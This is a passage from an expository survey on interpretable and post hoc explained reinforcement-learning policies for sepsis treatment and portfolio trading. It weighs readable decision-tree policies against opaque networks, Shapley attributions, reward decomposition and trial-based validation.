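A tree can also learn from rewards without copying a network. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called SYMPOL, whose trees average about 50 nodes. On Pendulum, a balancing task where scores closer to zero are better, SYMPOL scored −323, the neural network scored −191, and a larger tree copied from the network scored −854.

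By reading one of these trees, researchers found that an agent had learned the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square without stepping into lava, and it succeeded every time. But the tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava directly ahead. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but their developers would have needed the right test to discover the problem. Training with random positions fixed it.

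*SPOT* (2025) uses mathematical optimisation to search for the best tree policy, but may not scale to very large problems.

### A treatment policy made from doctors' habits

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, start with doctors' decisions instead of a neural network. They fit decision trees that predict which treatment a patient's doctor will choose. Each leaf contains patients whom doctors treat similarly, and the policy recommends the most common treatment in the leaf. If the records include everything that matters, the remaining differences in treatment within a leaf come from the doctors, not the patients.

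The researchers tried this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, for whom there were eight types of treatment, and on 11,482 patients with sepsis, for whom there were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Arthritis patients often stay on the same drug for years, so one tree predicts whether the patient will switch, another predicts the new drug, and a third predicts the first prescription. A doctor can read in the trees, for example, that patients who switch from taking only a TNF inhibitor (a drug that blocks an inflammatory protein) usually move to a combination that includes one.

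The table gives the estimated value of several policies, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients whose records the estimate really depends on.

| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406.1 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| One of the three most common, in proportion to use | −0.5 | 639.2 | 75.1 | 628.9 |
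| Of the three most common, the one with the best past outcomes | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Neural network (deep Q-learning) | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Neural network kept close to practice (batch-constrained Q-learning) | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |
| Doctors' actual choices | −1.1 | 779.0 | 71.6 | 2,297.0 |

The arthritis reward is 10 minus a disease activity score, and a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. The most common treatment therefore gives an average score of about 9.3, compared with 11.1 under the doctors' actual choices. The sepsis rewards match the AI Clinician's, so the values of 74.1 and 71.6 correspond to survival rates of 87.1 and 85.8 per cent. This gain is uncertain, because the middle half of the 50 estimates runs from 66.8 to 82.9.

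The estimate that random treatment would save 99 per cent of sepsis patients is absurd, and it depends on fewer than two patients. The neural network's estimate of 89.3 is based on just as little data. The readable policy has the advantage that researchers can estimate its value more reliably, but they have not shown that it is better than the neural networks.

They get this reliability by staying close to what doctors already do, so the policy cannot find a treatment that doctors rarely use. The version based on past outcomes, like any policy learned from hospital records, can also be wrong because of unrecorded differences between patients.

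### Does readability cost accuracy?

The evidence for Rudin's third premise is good in credit scoring. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize, and the paper reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque models. The team's entry was an additive model, which has the form

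score = f₁(age) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments) + …

Each f is a curve that a loan officer can look at on its own.

Results are similar on tabular medical data. Matsson and colleagues tested how well their trees predicted doctors' choices compared with a recurrent neural network, which takes in a patient's full history. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the network scored 88.1 for sepsis and an ordinary tree scored 86.9. For arthritis, the set of three trees scored 94.9 and the network scored 91.8.

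Readable models are not always as accurate as opaque ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models compete well with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. It adds that large collections of decision trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data, so the most accurate opaque model may not be a neural network. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that beat standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested, although logistic regression, which is based on a simple weighted sum, equalled it on one. Its developers consider the network interpretable too, because a sparse autoencoder turns its internal activity into cleaner features.

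Rudin warns that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the competing ones, which exaggerates the differences. This could explain some of the results favouring opaque models, but the same bias could affect the readable models that Rudin's paper presents as successes, because her team built them.

A developer may also conclude too early that readable models are less accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default, so a developer who tries only one may miss a better one. The study did not include opaque models, so it cannot show whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones.

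Some models that are called readable are hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models that also include pairs of inputs often learn shapes too jagged to compare with medical or financial knowledge. On six datasets, models that used smooth bumps instead were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as the jagged ones.

The results for policies are more mixed. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied neural networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows some of their scores alongside those of SYMPOL's much smaller trees. Higher scores are better on every task, but they can't be compared across tasks.

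| Task | Source | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | Ringer and Tokic | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | Ringer and Tokic | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (simulated robot) | Ringer and Tokic | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Marton and colleagues | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | Marton and colleagues | −57 | 241 |
| LavaGap (crossing a grid) | Marton and colleagues | 0.953 | 0.760 |

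A bad score does not rule out a good small tree. In a version of LunarLander with finer engine control, Ringer and Tokic pruned a large tree to 32 leaves, close to the size of SYMPOL's trees. The pruned tree averaged 206 against the network's 262, though its scores varied a lot from one landing to the next. Small trees can clearly do much better than −57, but finding good ones is harder.

Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 simplified copies of neural network policies, in the form of trees, formulas and tiny neural networks. No form was best on every task. None of the copies, including the tiny neural networks, could master Seaquest, a video game described by 180 numbers. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a successful policy could be. This suggests that the portfolio agent of Go and colleagues, which has 308 inputs, may be hard to simplify, more so than a sepsis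 policy with 48.

The claim that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones is weakest for images and waveforms. Rudin limits it to data with meaningful columns, and agrees that the choice of algorithm matters for pixels and sound. For images, Rudin offers a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and such networks have been about as accurate as ordinary ones. A person can follow how the resemblances add up, but not how another part of the network determines what counts as a resemblance.

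Tree policies for video games have the same limitation. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions of the ball and paddle, not the pixels. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent readable policies for games assume a neural network has already picked out the objects on the screen. A tree that chooses treatments from patients' ECGs would probably need a similar network to measure the heartbeat, and a doctor could not read that network.

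### When the tree is too large to read

A decision tree with at most four questions per decision has up to 16 leaves, and a doctor can read it in a few minutes. With 12 questions, it can have 4,096 leaves. The doctor can still follow one patient's path through it, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah nearly matched its neural network's performance, but with 9,757 nodes it was hardly readable.

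Rudin replies that the people affected often need only one short reason. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of missed payments. An applicant who meets that condition can see the full reason for the refusal without reading the others. But a supervisor looking for flawed conditions still has to check all of them.

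Software can do some of the checking. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs to their 769-node Pong tree could change before its action changed, which took under three seconds per state. For a neural network, a leading tool took between 12 and 649 seconds in four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. But software checks only what someone specifies, and Kohler and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to specify checks that cover every risk.

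### When a clear rule is wrong

A rule can be easy to read and medically unjustified. A model can make predictions from correlations alone, and Rudin agrees that an input's importance in a readable model does not show that it causes the outcome. For example, a decision tree for sepsis could recommend against vasopressors above a certain lactate level only because the patients who received them were already dying. A hurried doctor might trust the rule because it looks clear and precise.

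The usual reply is that doctors can at least see the rule and object to it. They can also choose among several trees, since many may predict equally well. Rudin considers this an advantage because experts can pick the tree that makes the most sense to them, but she acknowledges that other researchers disagree. If ten equally accurate trees give ten different reasons for the same dose, the data do not show which reason is right, and experts may choose the one that matches what they already believe.

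Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, defends readable models on more practical grounds. Grote argues that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients and that doctors and machines decide well together. For both purposes, Grote finds building readable models more promising than explaining opaque ones or relying on their tested reliability. A hospital that accepted this reasoning would still have to test whether its doctors make better decisions with the readable model.

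### Who has to prove what

Readable models also take more work. Billa and colleagues found that training takes much longer with methods designed to keep models small, and experts have to help decide what counts as readable in their field. Companies have little reason to pay for this work, since customers could copy a three-line rule for free. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that anyone may then use, and admits that a ban on opaque models could discourage companies from building useful systems if applied too broadly.

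The proposed ban also depends on knowing which model is more accurate. For loan defaults, a bank can compare both models' predictions with what borrowers later did. For sepsis, the neural network's apparent advantage over the readable policy is based on the equivalent of 1.7 patients. This evidence is far too weak to show that the opaque policy is better, but critics cannot show that a readable policy is just as good either. The hospital could therefore keep using the opaque policy if the burden of proof were on critics, but not if it were on the hospital.

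## The view that an opaque policy should be explained afterwards

A hospital that keeps an opaque policy because it seems to perform best still has to answer its doctors' questions. Supporters of post hoc explanation think it can do so without giving up the policy. Developers train whatever policy works best, then use separate methods to explain its actions. Because these methods don't affect the dose or the trade, they should not make the policy less accurate.

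Supporters also point out that no single kind of explanation can answer every question people ask. A small decision tree shows a doctor which rule applied to a patient, but not what is likely to happen next or how similar patients fared.

Developers can misjudge what people want to know. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team whose system estimates a patient's risk of cerebral palsy. The team first gave clinicians only the estimate, to see what explanations they would ask for. The team had assumed the clinicians would want technical explanations of how the system worked, but they wanted to compare the estimate with their own judgement. In one case, a clinician saw signs of the condition that two colleagues did not. She went to that moment in the recording, and the group compared what they saw with what the system had detected.

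### Policies, sequences and single actions

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, by what their methods explain. The survey lists 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. Saulières suggests that sequences get little attention because researchers borrowed their methods from work on classifiers, which make one decision at a time. The gap matters because a patient's death or a month of trading losses usually follows many actions.

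The main methods suit different stakeholders:

| Method | What it explains | Question | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One action | Which inputs pushed this weight up or down? | Trader, risk manager |
| Reward decomposition | One action | What should this dose gain, and at what cost? | Clinician, developer |
| Expected consequences | An action or a plan | What would happen if I did something else? | Clinician |
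| Similar training cases | One action | Which past patients support this dose? | Clinician, patient |
| Counterfactual state | One action | What would have to be different to change the dose? | Clinician, patient |
| Important moments | A sequence | Which decisions led to this loss? | Hospital, risk manager |
| Policy summary | The whole policy | How does it act when the choice matters most? | Regulator, financial supervisor |

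Researchers have rarely checked whether the methods answer these questions. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly in the field, only 55 included a study with users.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an action. The best-known version comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to divide a payoff fairly among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of three parties that have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a vote together, so each party gets a third of the credit.

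For a policy, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the action. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group C that leaves out input i. The term v(C) is the policy's average output when only the inputs in C are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when input i is added to C. The first bracket weights the groups so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

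A hypothetical agent decides how much of a portfolio to put into one stock. Its two inputs are momentum, meaning how much the price has risen lately, and volatility, meaning how much the price swings.

| Known inputs | Portfolio weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Momentum | 0.30 |
| Volatility | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.15 |

There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

Momentum: ½(0.30 − 0.10) + ½(0.15 − 0.05) = +0.15

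Volatility: ½(0.05 − 0.10) + ½(0.15 − 0.30) = −0.10

The shares add up to 0.05, the difference between the actual weight of 0.15 and the starting weight of 0.10. A trader learns that momentum raised the weight and volatility lowered it. But the single figure of −0.10 for volatility doesn't show that volatility lowers the weight by 0.05 on its own and by 0.15 once momentum is known.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total change, inputs that always make the same difference must get equal shares, and an input that never makes a difference must get nothing. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each input's share must be the sum of its shares in those two models.

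The conditions do not specify how to treat an input as unknown. A neural network needs a number for every input, so the researcher tries many plausible values for the unknown ones and averages the results. The values can come from all patients, or only from patients who match on the known inputs. The first choice may combine a dying patient's lactate with a healthy person's blood pressure, and the second requires a good estimate of which values occur together. The two choices can give different shares for the same dose.

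Researchers must also decide which quantity to divide. Beechey and colleagues separate the agent's choice of action, the return it earns and its prediction of that return. If the best dose were the same for every patient, age could still have a large share in the predicted chance of survival, but its share in the choice of dose would be zero. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), shows that Shapley values for an agent's value estimates do not explain its behaviour. A doctor could therefore mistake an accurate explanation of a Q-value for an explanation of the dose.

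The exact calculation needs a value for every possible group of inputs, and 48 inputs can form about 281 trillion groups. The usual tool, SHAP, instead estimates the shares from a sample of groups. Its Kernel SHAP version works with any model, while DeepSHAP is only for neural networks.

Other attribution methods don't use Shapley values. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's state, runs the policy on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. For images, researchers can blur one small patch at a time and measure how much the agent's output changes. Of the 54 works on feature importance that Saulières found, 32 produce images with the important regions highlighted, which are no use for a table of vital signs.

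### Splitting the Q-value into parts

An attribution shows which inputs mattered but not what the action is supposed to achieve. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, address this by dividing the reward into named components. The Q-value then divides in the same way:

Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + Q₃(s,a) + …

Each part is the total the agent expects from one component. The numbers below are invented and cover two possible doses for one sepsis patient. Dose A is mostly fluid, and dose B relies more on a vasopressor.

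| Component | Dose A | Dose B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| Organ function | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Harm from excess fluid | −12 | −3 | −9 |
| Vasopressor side effects | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Total Q-value | 63 | 59 | +4 |

The policy recommends dose A. If survival is worth +100 and death −100, as for the AI Clinician, the survival row corresponds to survival chances of 85 and 81 per cent. The doctor can see that dose A offers better odds of survival but a greater risk from excess fluid. For a patient with a weak heart, the doctor might reasonably decide that the policy gives that risk too little weight.

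A table with ten or more components would be hard to take in at a bedside. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 9, so the survival advantage of 8 is not enough alone, but survival and organ function together total 11. The short explanation is that dose A is better for survival and organ function, which together outweigh the harm from excess fluid.

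The parts of a decomposed Q-value must all describe the same future. An older training method updates each part as if the agent would choose every later action for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid game, where the agent stopped directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. The decomposed Q-values revealed the cause. Taking the treasure ended the game. For any other move, the gold part included gold bars the agent would go on to collect elsewhere, and the treasure part still included the treasure.

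Their own method first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value, then moves every part toward

r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺)

where r_c is the reward just received for component c. They proved that, when the Q-values are stored in a table, the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy. With neural networks they had no such proof, but in the grid game the parts came very close to the correct values.

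Reward decomposition works only if the reward has meaningful parts. The AI Clinician's reward can't be decomposed because it has only one part, survival. Raghu and colleagues' reward would divide naturally into survival, organ failure and blood lactate. The reward for Go and colleagues' portfolio agent would divide into gains and trading costs, and a risk manager would notice at once that it leaves out risk.

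Developers can use the same method to find out why training has failed, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) do in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

### Comparing the policy with the doctor's own plan

A doctor who questions a dose often has another one in mind. The method of van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, compares what should happen under each. Suppose a doctor asks why the policy gives more fluid now instead of starting a vasopressor. The later doses matter too, so the method builds a complete alternative policy:

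Q_alternative(s,a) = Q_learned(s,a) + Q_user(s,a)

The added term raises the value of the doctor's preferred actions just enough to exceed that of the policy's own choices. It fades as the patient's condition moves away from the present one, until the learned policy determines the actions again.

A transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, then simulates both policies for several steps. Other models translate the simulated states into terms the user knows, such as "low blood pressure". Finally, a program picks out the consequences that occur under only one policy and puts them into a sentence.

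Before agreeing to the first dose, a doctor who is given an explanation of the whole policy can see the later doses that the recommendation depends on. In a pilot survey of 82 people by van der Waa and colleagues, participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of one action.

But the forecast may have nothing to do with how the policy chose the dose. Raghu and colleagues' network outputs 25 Q-values and does not predict the next blood test. The forecast would have to come from a second model trained on hospital records, which contain little data on doses that doctors rarely give. It might justify the dose, but the network did not use it to choose the dose.

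### Pointing to past patients

Doctors often justify a treatment by how earlier patients did on it. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that works in a similar way. It estimates the value of an action as a weighted average of past results:

v(a) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

The weights add up to one. Suppose the three closest precedents for a dose have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two patients survived (+100 each) while the third died (−100). The estimated value is 60, which corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of survival. The doctor can open the three records and judge whether the comparison is fair.

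To find the precedents, a neural network turns each patient's history and treatment into a list of numbers. The method then looks for a small group of past cases whose weighted average closely matches the new patient's list. If no average comes close enough, the dose goes beyond what the records support and the agent rejects it. This safeguard is useful because policies that maximise estimated value tend to favour those doses.

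The agent uses these precedents to choose the dose, so they are not a post hoc explanation. However, a neural network still determines which patients count as similar, and the doctor can't read that network.

Finding precedents is harder for a model that did not use them to decide. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) does this for the reward models that developers use to train language models. It warns that even the nearest training example may be quite different from the case being explained. Several combinations of examples may match the case equally well, so two doctors could receive different precedents for the same dose. Sun and colleagues avoid this second problem by choosing the most compact group of cases, which they prove is unique under mild conditions.

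### Changing the patient until the dose changes

A counterfactual state differs slightly from the actual one and would have led the policy to act differently. A doctor might learn that the policy would not have recommended a vasopressor if the patient's blood pressure had been 68 instead of 61. Counterfactual states would also help the doctor with the suspect blood result in Habli and colleagues' example. A trader could ask how far the price would have to rise before the agent stopped buying.

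The altered state also has to make sense. Saulières shows two counterfactuals for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, meant to explain why the agent moved right instead of left. In one, from an earlier method, Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the screen, so the image explains nothing. In the other, she is safe in the left part of the maze. In medicine, a flawed method could similarly describe a patient with blood results that can never occur together.

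A developer can check a counterfactual by running the policy on the altered state. If the dose changes, the explanation is true, but it may be incomplete. Many other alterations may also change the dose, and a doctor shown only one could conclude that the other inputs did not matter. The survey found only five works of this kind.

### Showing how the policy behaves

A regulator or financial supervisor who has to judge a whole policy cannot read an explanation for every action. A summary instead shows a small selection of situations and what the agent did in them. The best-known algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, selects the most important situations. It measures importance by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, much as VIPER does when it chooses training examples for a decision tree (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). HIGHLIGHTS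 adds the moments before and after each important situation for context, and a second version also avoids showing near-duplicates.

The selection is reliable only if the Q-values are accurate. If a policy wrongly estimated that every dose was equally good for patients with a rare heart condition, those patients would get an importance score close to zero, and the summary would leave out the patients whom the policy is most likely to harm.

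Methods for sequences are more useful after something has gone wrong. One of them, EDGE, learns to predict the final reward of a sequence and marks the steps that mattered most. In the video game Pong, it can identify the moments that led to a defeat. A hospital investigating a death could use such a method to decide which of a patient's 18 four-hourly doses to examine first. The marked doses would only be leads, since the patient might have died whatever the treatment.

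### Portfolio agents with explanations

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, Liu and Yang (2025) apply DeepSHAP to agents that invest in the 200 largest American stocks and can also bet on prices falling. The agents receive factors, broad influences on many stocks' returns such as the overall market or company size. DeepSHAP estimates how much each factor in each recent month contributed to a stock's weight in the portfolio. Liu and Yang then average each factor's contributions over the months.

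The main example is the software company Oracle in 2020. In April the agent held the stock, mostly because of the market factor, and profited when the price rose. In December it bet against Oracle, mainly because of the size and market factors, and lost money when the price rose again. A manager can calculate each factor's contribution at the start of a month, before the result is known, and could have questioned a bet against the market in December.

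The figures do not show why the market factor had this effect. Liu and Yang add their own explanation for April, which is that governments were spending heavily to support their economies during the pandemic. They conclude that the agent was right to rely on the market factor, but the agent received only five factors and no news about government spending.

Liu and Yang's Oracle example also comes from one of their weaker agents, which used five standard factors and had a compound return of 2.87 per cent in tests on the years 2000 to 2020. Their best agent returned 24.58 per cent using factors that a neural network had derived with the help of 94 company characteristics. They acknowledge that standard factors are easier to interpret in economic terms. The detailed explanation is therefore of a policy that investors would have little reason to choose, although supporters of post hoc explanation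 promise that investors can keep the best policy and still understand it.

*SAMP-HDRL* (Ren, Abudurexiti and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP to a system of several agents. The system divides stocks into a high-quality group and an ordinary group. An upper-level agent studies the whole market, and lower-level agents then divide the money within each group. In tests on data from 2019 to 2021, the system's return was at least 5 per cent higher than the strongest competing method's. The SHAP analysis showed a "diversified + concentrated" pattern of decisions across the levels. This helps a developer check that the levels do different jobs, but it would not tell a client why the system bought a particular stock.

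### "Ersatz understanding"

The main objection is that post hoc explanations do not give the actual reasons for a policy's output. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call them "fool's gold". In the methods they criticise, a second algorithm imitates the opaque one and supplies reasons that may have no causal connection with the opaque one's output. Doctors then wrongly believe they understand the system better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

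They describe several ways this could do harm. Two nearly identical patients may get very different explanations. After a mistake, a plausible but wrong explanation can mislead investigators. Doctors may also turn a partial explanation into a convincing story and become overconfident. Medicine has a long history of treatments that seemed to make sense but turned out to be useless or harmful.

Babic and colleagues also dispute the claim that explanations come with no loss of accuracy. If regulators approved only systems that a simple model could imitate well, developers would have to avoid the most complex ones, which may be the most accurate for images and genetic data. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials. But for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would require a readable model even if it were less accurate.

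The objection is strongest against the rationale in Pei and colleagues' sepsis system, which a language model writes after other models have chosen the dose. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that explanations that are plausible but not valid can increase trust without any basis. The objection also applies to LIME, whose weighted sum imitates the policy. It is weaker against reward decomposition, because the agent picks the action with the highest total and the table shows the numbers that make up that total, though not how the network arrived at them. A counterfactual does not rely on imitation either, provided someone has run the policy itself on the altered patient.

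Babic and colleagues even recommend something very similar. They suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds, which they expect to build trust better than a generated explanation would.

### The case for useful approximations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are not literally true. In the same way, a doctor may gain a functional understanding of a policy, which means being able to predict how changing its inputs will change its output. Hatherley and colleagues cite one experiment in which explanations improved such predictions. In another, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when it highlighted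 the relevant parts of the X-ray.

Hatherley and colleagues also see no reason to hold software's explanations to a higher standard than doctors'. Doctors often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased or overconfident, yet their colleagues rely on them. To limit overconfidence, Hatherley and colleagues suggest that doctors record their own judgement before seeing the system's, or see several explanations instead of one.

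A post hoc explanation is only partly comparable to the reasons a colleague gives. If a colleague says that high lactate calls for a vasopressor, other doctors can expect the same advice for the next patient with high lactate. A post hoc explanation doesn't justify that expectation unless someone has checked the explanation against the policy.

Their argument about justification has the same difficulty. Hatherley and colleagues think explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, especially alongside information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it fails. They add in a footnote that a good justification need not be the real reason. A manager might reject a proposal for lack of money but really be worried about how it would affect their own job. Lack of money is still a good reason, but they concede that it is a poor guide to action, because finding the money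 would not change the decision. Similarly, if an explanation wrongly attributes a recommended dose to high lactate, a doctor who learns that the lactate result was a laboratory error will expect the recommendation to change, but it may not.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Babic and colleagues mainly oppose making explanations a condition of approval, while Hatherley and colleagues argue only that explanations are worth having. A regulator could agree with both by letting a hospital use explanations that help its doctors but not accepting them as evidence that the policy is safe.

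## The view that tested results matter more than reasons

If explanations cannot show that a policy is safe, a hospital needs other evidence. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the hospital should rely on test results and choose the policy that works best, even if nobody can say why it works.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. London argues that structural engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain each choice in a bridge's design, but doctors often have no such knowledge. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

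Medical theories also have a poor record. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, fail there. Some theories have done serious harm, even though a doctor could have used them to give patients a clear reason for their treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Another false theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. In a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and vitamin A for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

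London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, careful testing matters more than explanation. If an opaque system detects 95 per cent of cancers and a readable one detects 92 per cent, the readable one misses 300 more cases among 10,000 people with cancer. London calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some other benefit that makes up for such losses. This criticism applies only where readability reduces accuracy, which Rudin thinks is rare for tabular data.

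Critics of opaque models often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients died less often only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide who needed intensive care could have killed patients with asthma. Rich Caruana and the other researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight for asthma.

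London replies that the network's prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. Developers should therefore specify what a system is for, as they do for a drug, and hospitals should use it only for decisions it has been tested on. London also wants tests on several datasets, a trial that compares the system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and regular checks once the system is in use. But someone still has to notice that a prediction depends on the usual care, which is easier when the model is readable.

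### Is a policy like a drug?

A hospital could test a policy the way researchers test a drug, by randomly assigning some patients to doctors who see the policy's recommendations and others to doctors who don't. If fewer patients die in the first group, the policy helps on average, whatever the reasons for its recommendations.

However, patients take a drug at a few fixed doses, while a policy can recommend something different in every state. Suppose 1,000 patients in the first group each stay for 72 hours and receive a recommendation every four hours. That makes 18,000 recommendations, or an average of 24 for each of the AI Clinician's 750 states, but some rare states might not occur at all. The trial could show that the policy saves lives overall without showing whether its dose for an unusual patient is safe.

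Drug trials also produce averages, and London points out that doctors regularly treat patients who differ from those in the trials. But a doctor who gives aspirin to an unusual patient is still giving the substance the trial tested. A policy might recommend a dose for that patient that it never recommended to anyone in its trial.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become unreliable. In their example, a system learns that severe cancer is common in a district with a toxic factory. When the factory closes five years later, the extra risk disappears, but the system still overestimates the severity of cancers there, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. This is hard to detect because a patient who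 recovers from an operation they didn't need looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

These trials have to be large. If 20 per cent of sepsis patients die under ordinary care and the policy would reduce this to 18 per cent, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would have to start again if the developers changed the policy substantially. Developers therefore usually begin with hospital records, which provide little evidence about doses that doctors rarely gave. Anyone who accepts London's argument still has to decide whether such records can show that a policy is reliable or whether a trial is necessary.

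### Profit and loss limits

Similarly, a trading firm could keep an agent that makes money without asking for its reasons, as long as the firm limits how much the agent can lose. It might cap the share of a portfolio in any one stock or stop all trading after a certain daily loss.

How quickly profits can show that an agent is any good depends on how many results it produces. A rough rule for telling skill from luck is

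results needed ≈ (2 × typical variation ÷ average gain)²

Suppose an agent that executes orders saves an average of $20 per order, and the savings typically vary by $400. The firm needs about 1,600 orders to test it, which a busy bank could collect quickly. If a portfolio agent beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a typical variation of 15 points, the firm needs about 36 years of results. The rule also assumes the market doesn't change in the meantime.

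Loss limits are useful because they work whatever the agent's reasons are. But a daily limit takes effect only after the agent has lost the money, and it doesn't stop an agent that loses slightly less than the limit every day. Limits also protect a firm better than they would protect a patient, since a firm can decide in advance how much money it can afford to lose.

### Validation instead of explanation

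A hospital can use a trial to decide whether to adopt a policy, but doctors have to make decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods cannot support these patient-level decisions, and that rigorous validation is a more direct way to make medical AI safe.

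*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) illustrates the trouble with explanations of single classifications. In its example, a system classifies a patient as high risk and highlights the parts of a breast scan that influenced it most. A doctor who has looked at the same areas and disagrees learns which areas influenced the system, but not why they should indicate high risk. Hatherley viewed such explanations more favourably in the 2025 defence written with Munch and Bjerring.

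In a 2020 talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also warned that doctors may trust a recommendation more when it comes with an explanation, even if it is wrong. Ghassemi thinks they would benefit more from knowing when a model is likely to fail, for example because of the population in its training data.

Ghassemi would still use explanations to audit and monitor models for flaws and bias. An auditor has time to compare thousands of explanations and test whatever looks suspicious. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they checked their saliency maps by swapping the markers on chest X-rays. A misleading map would have wasted some of their time, but it could lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

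### Reliability as a reason to believe

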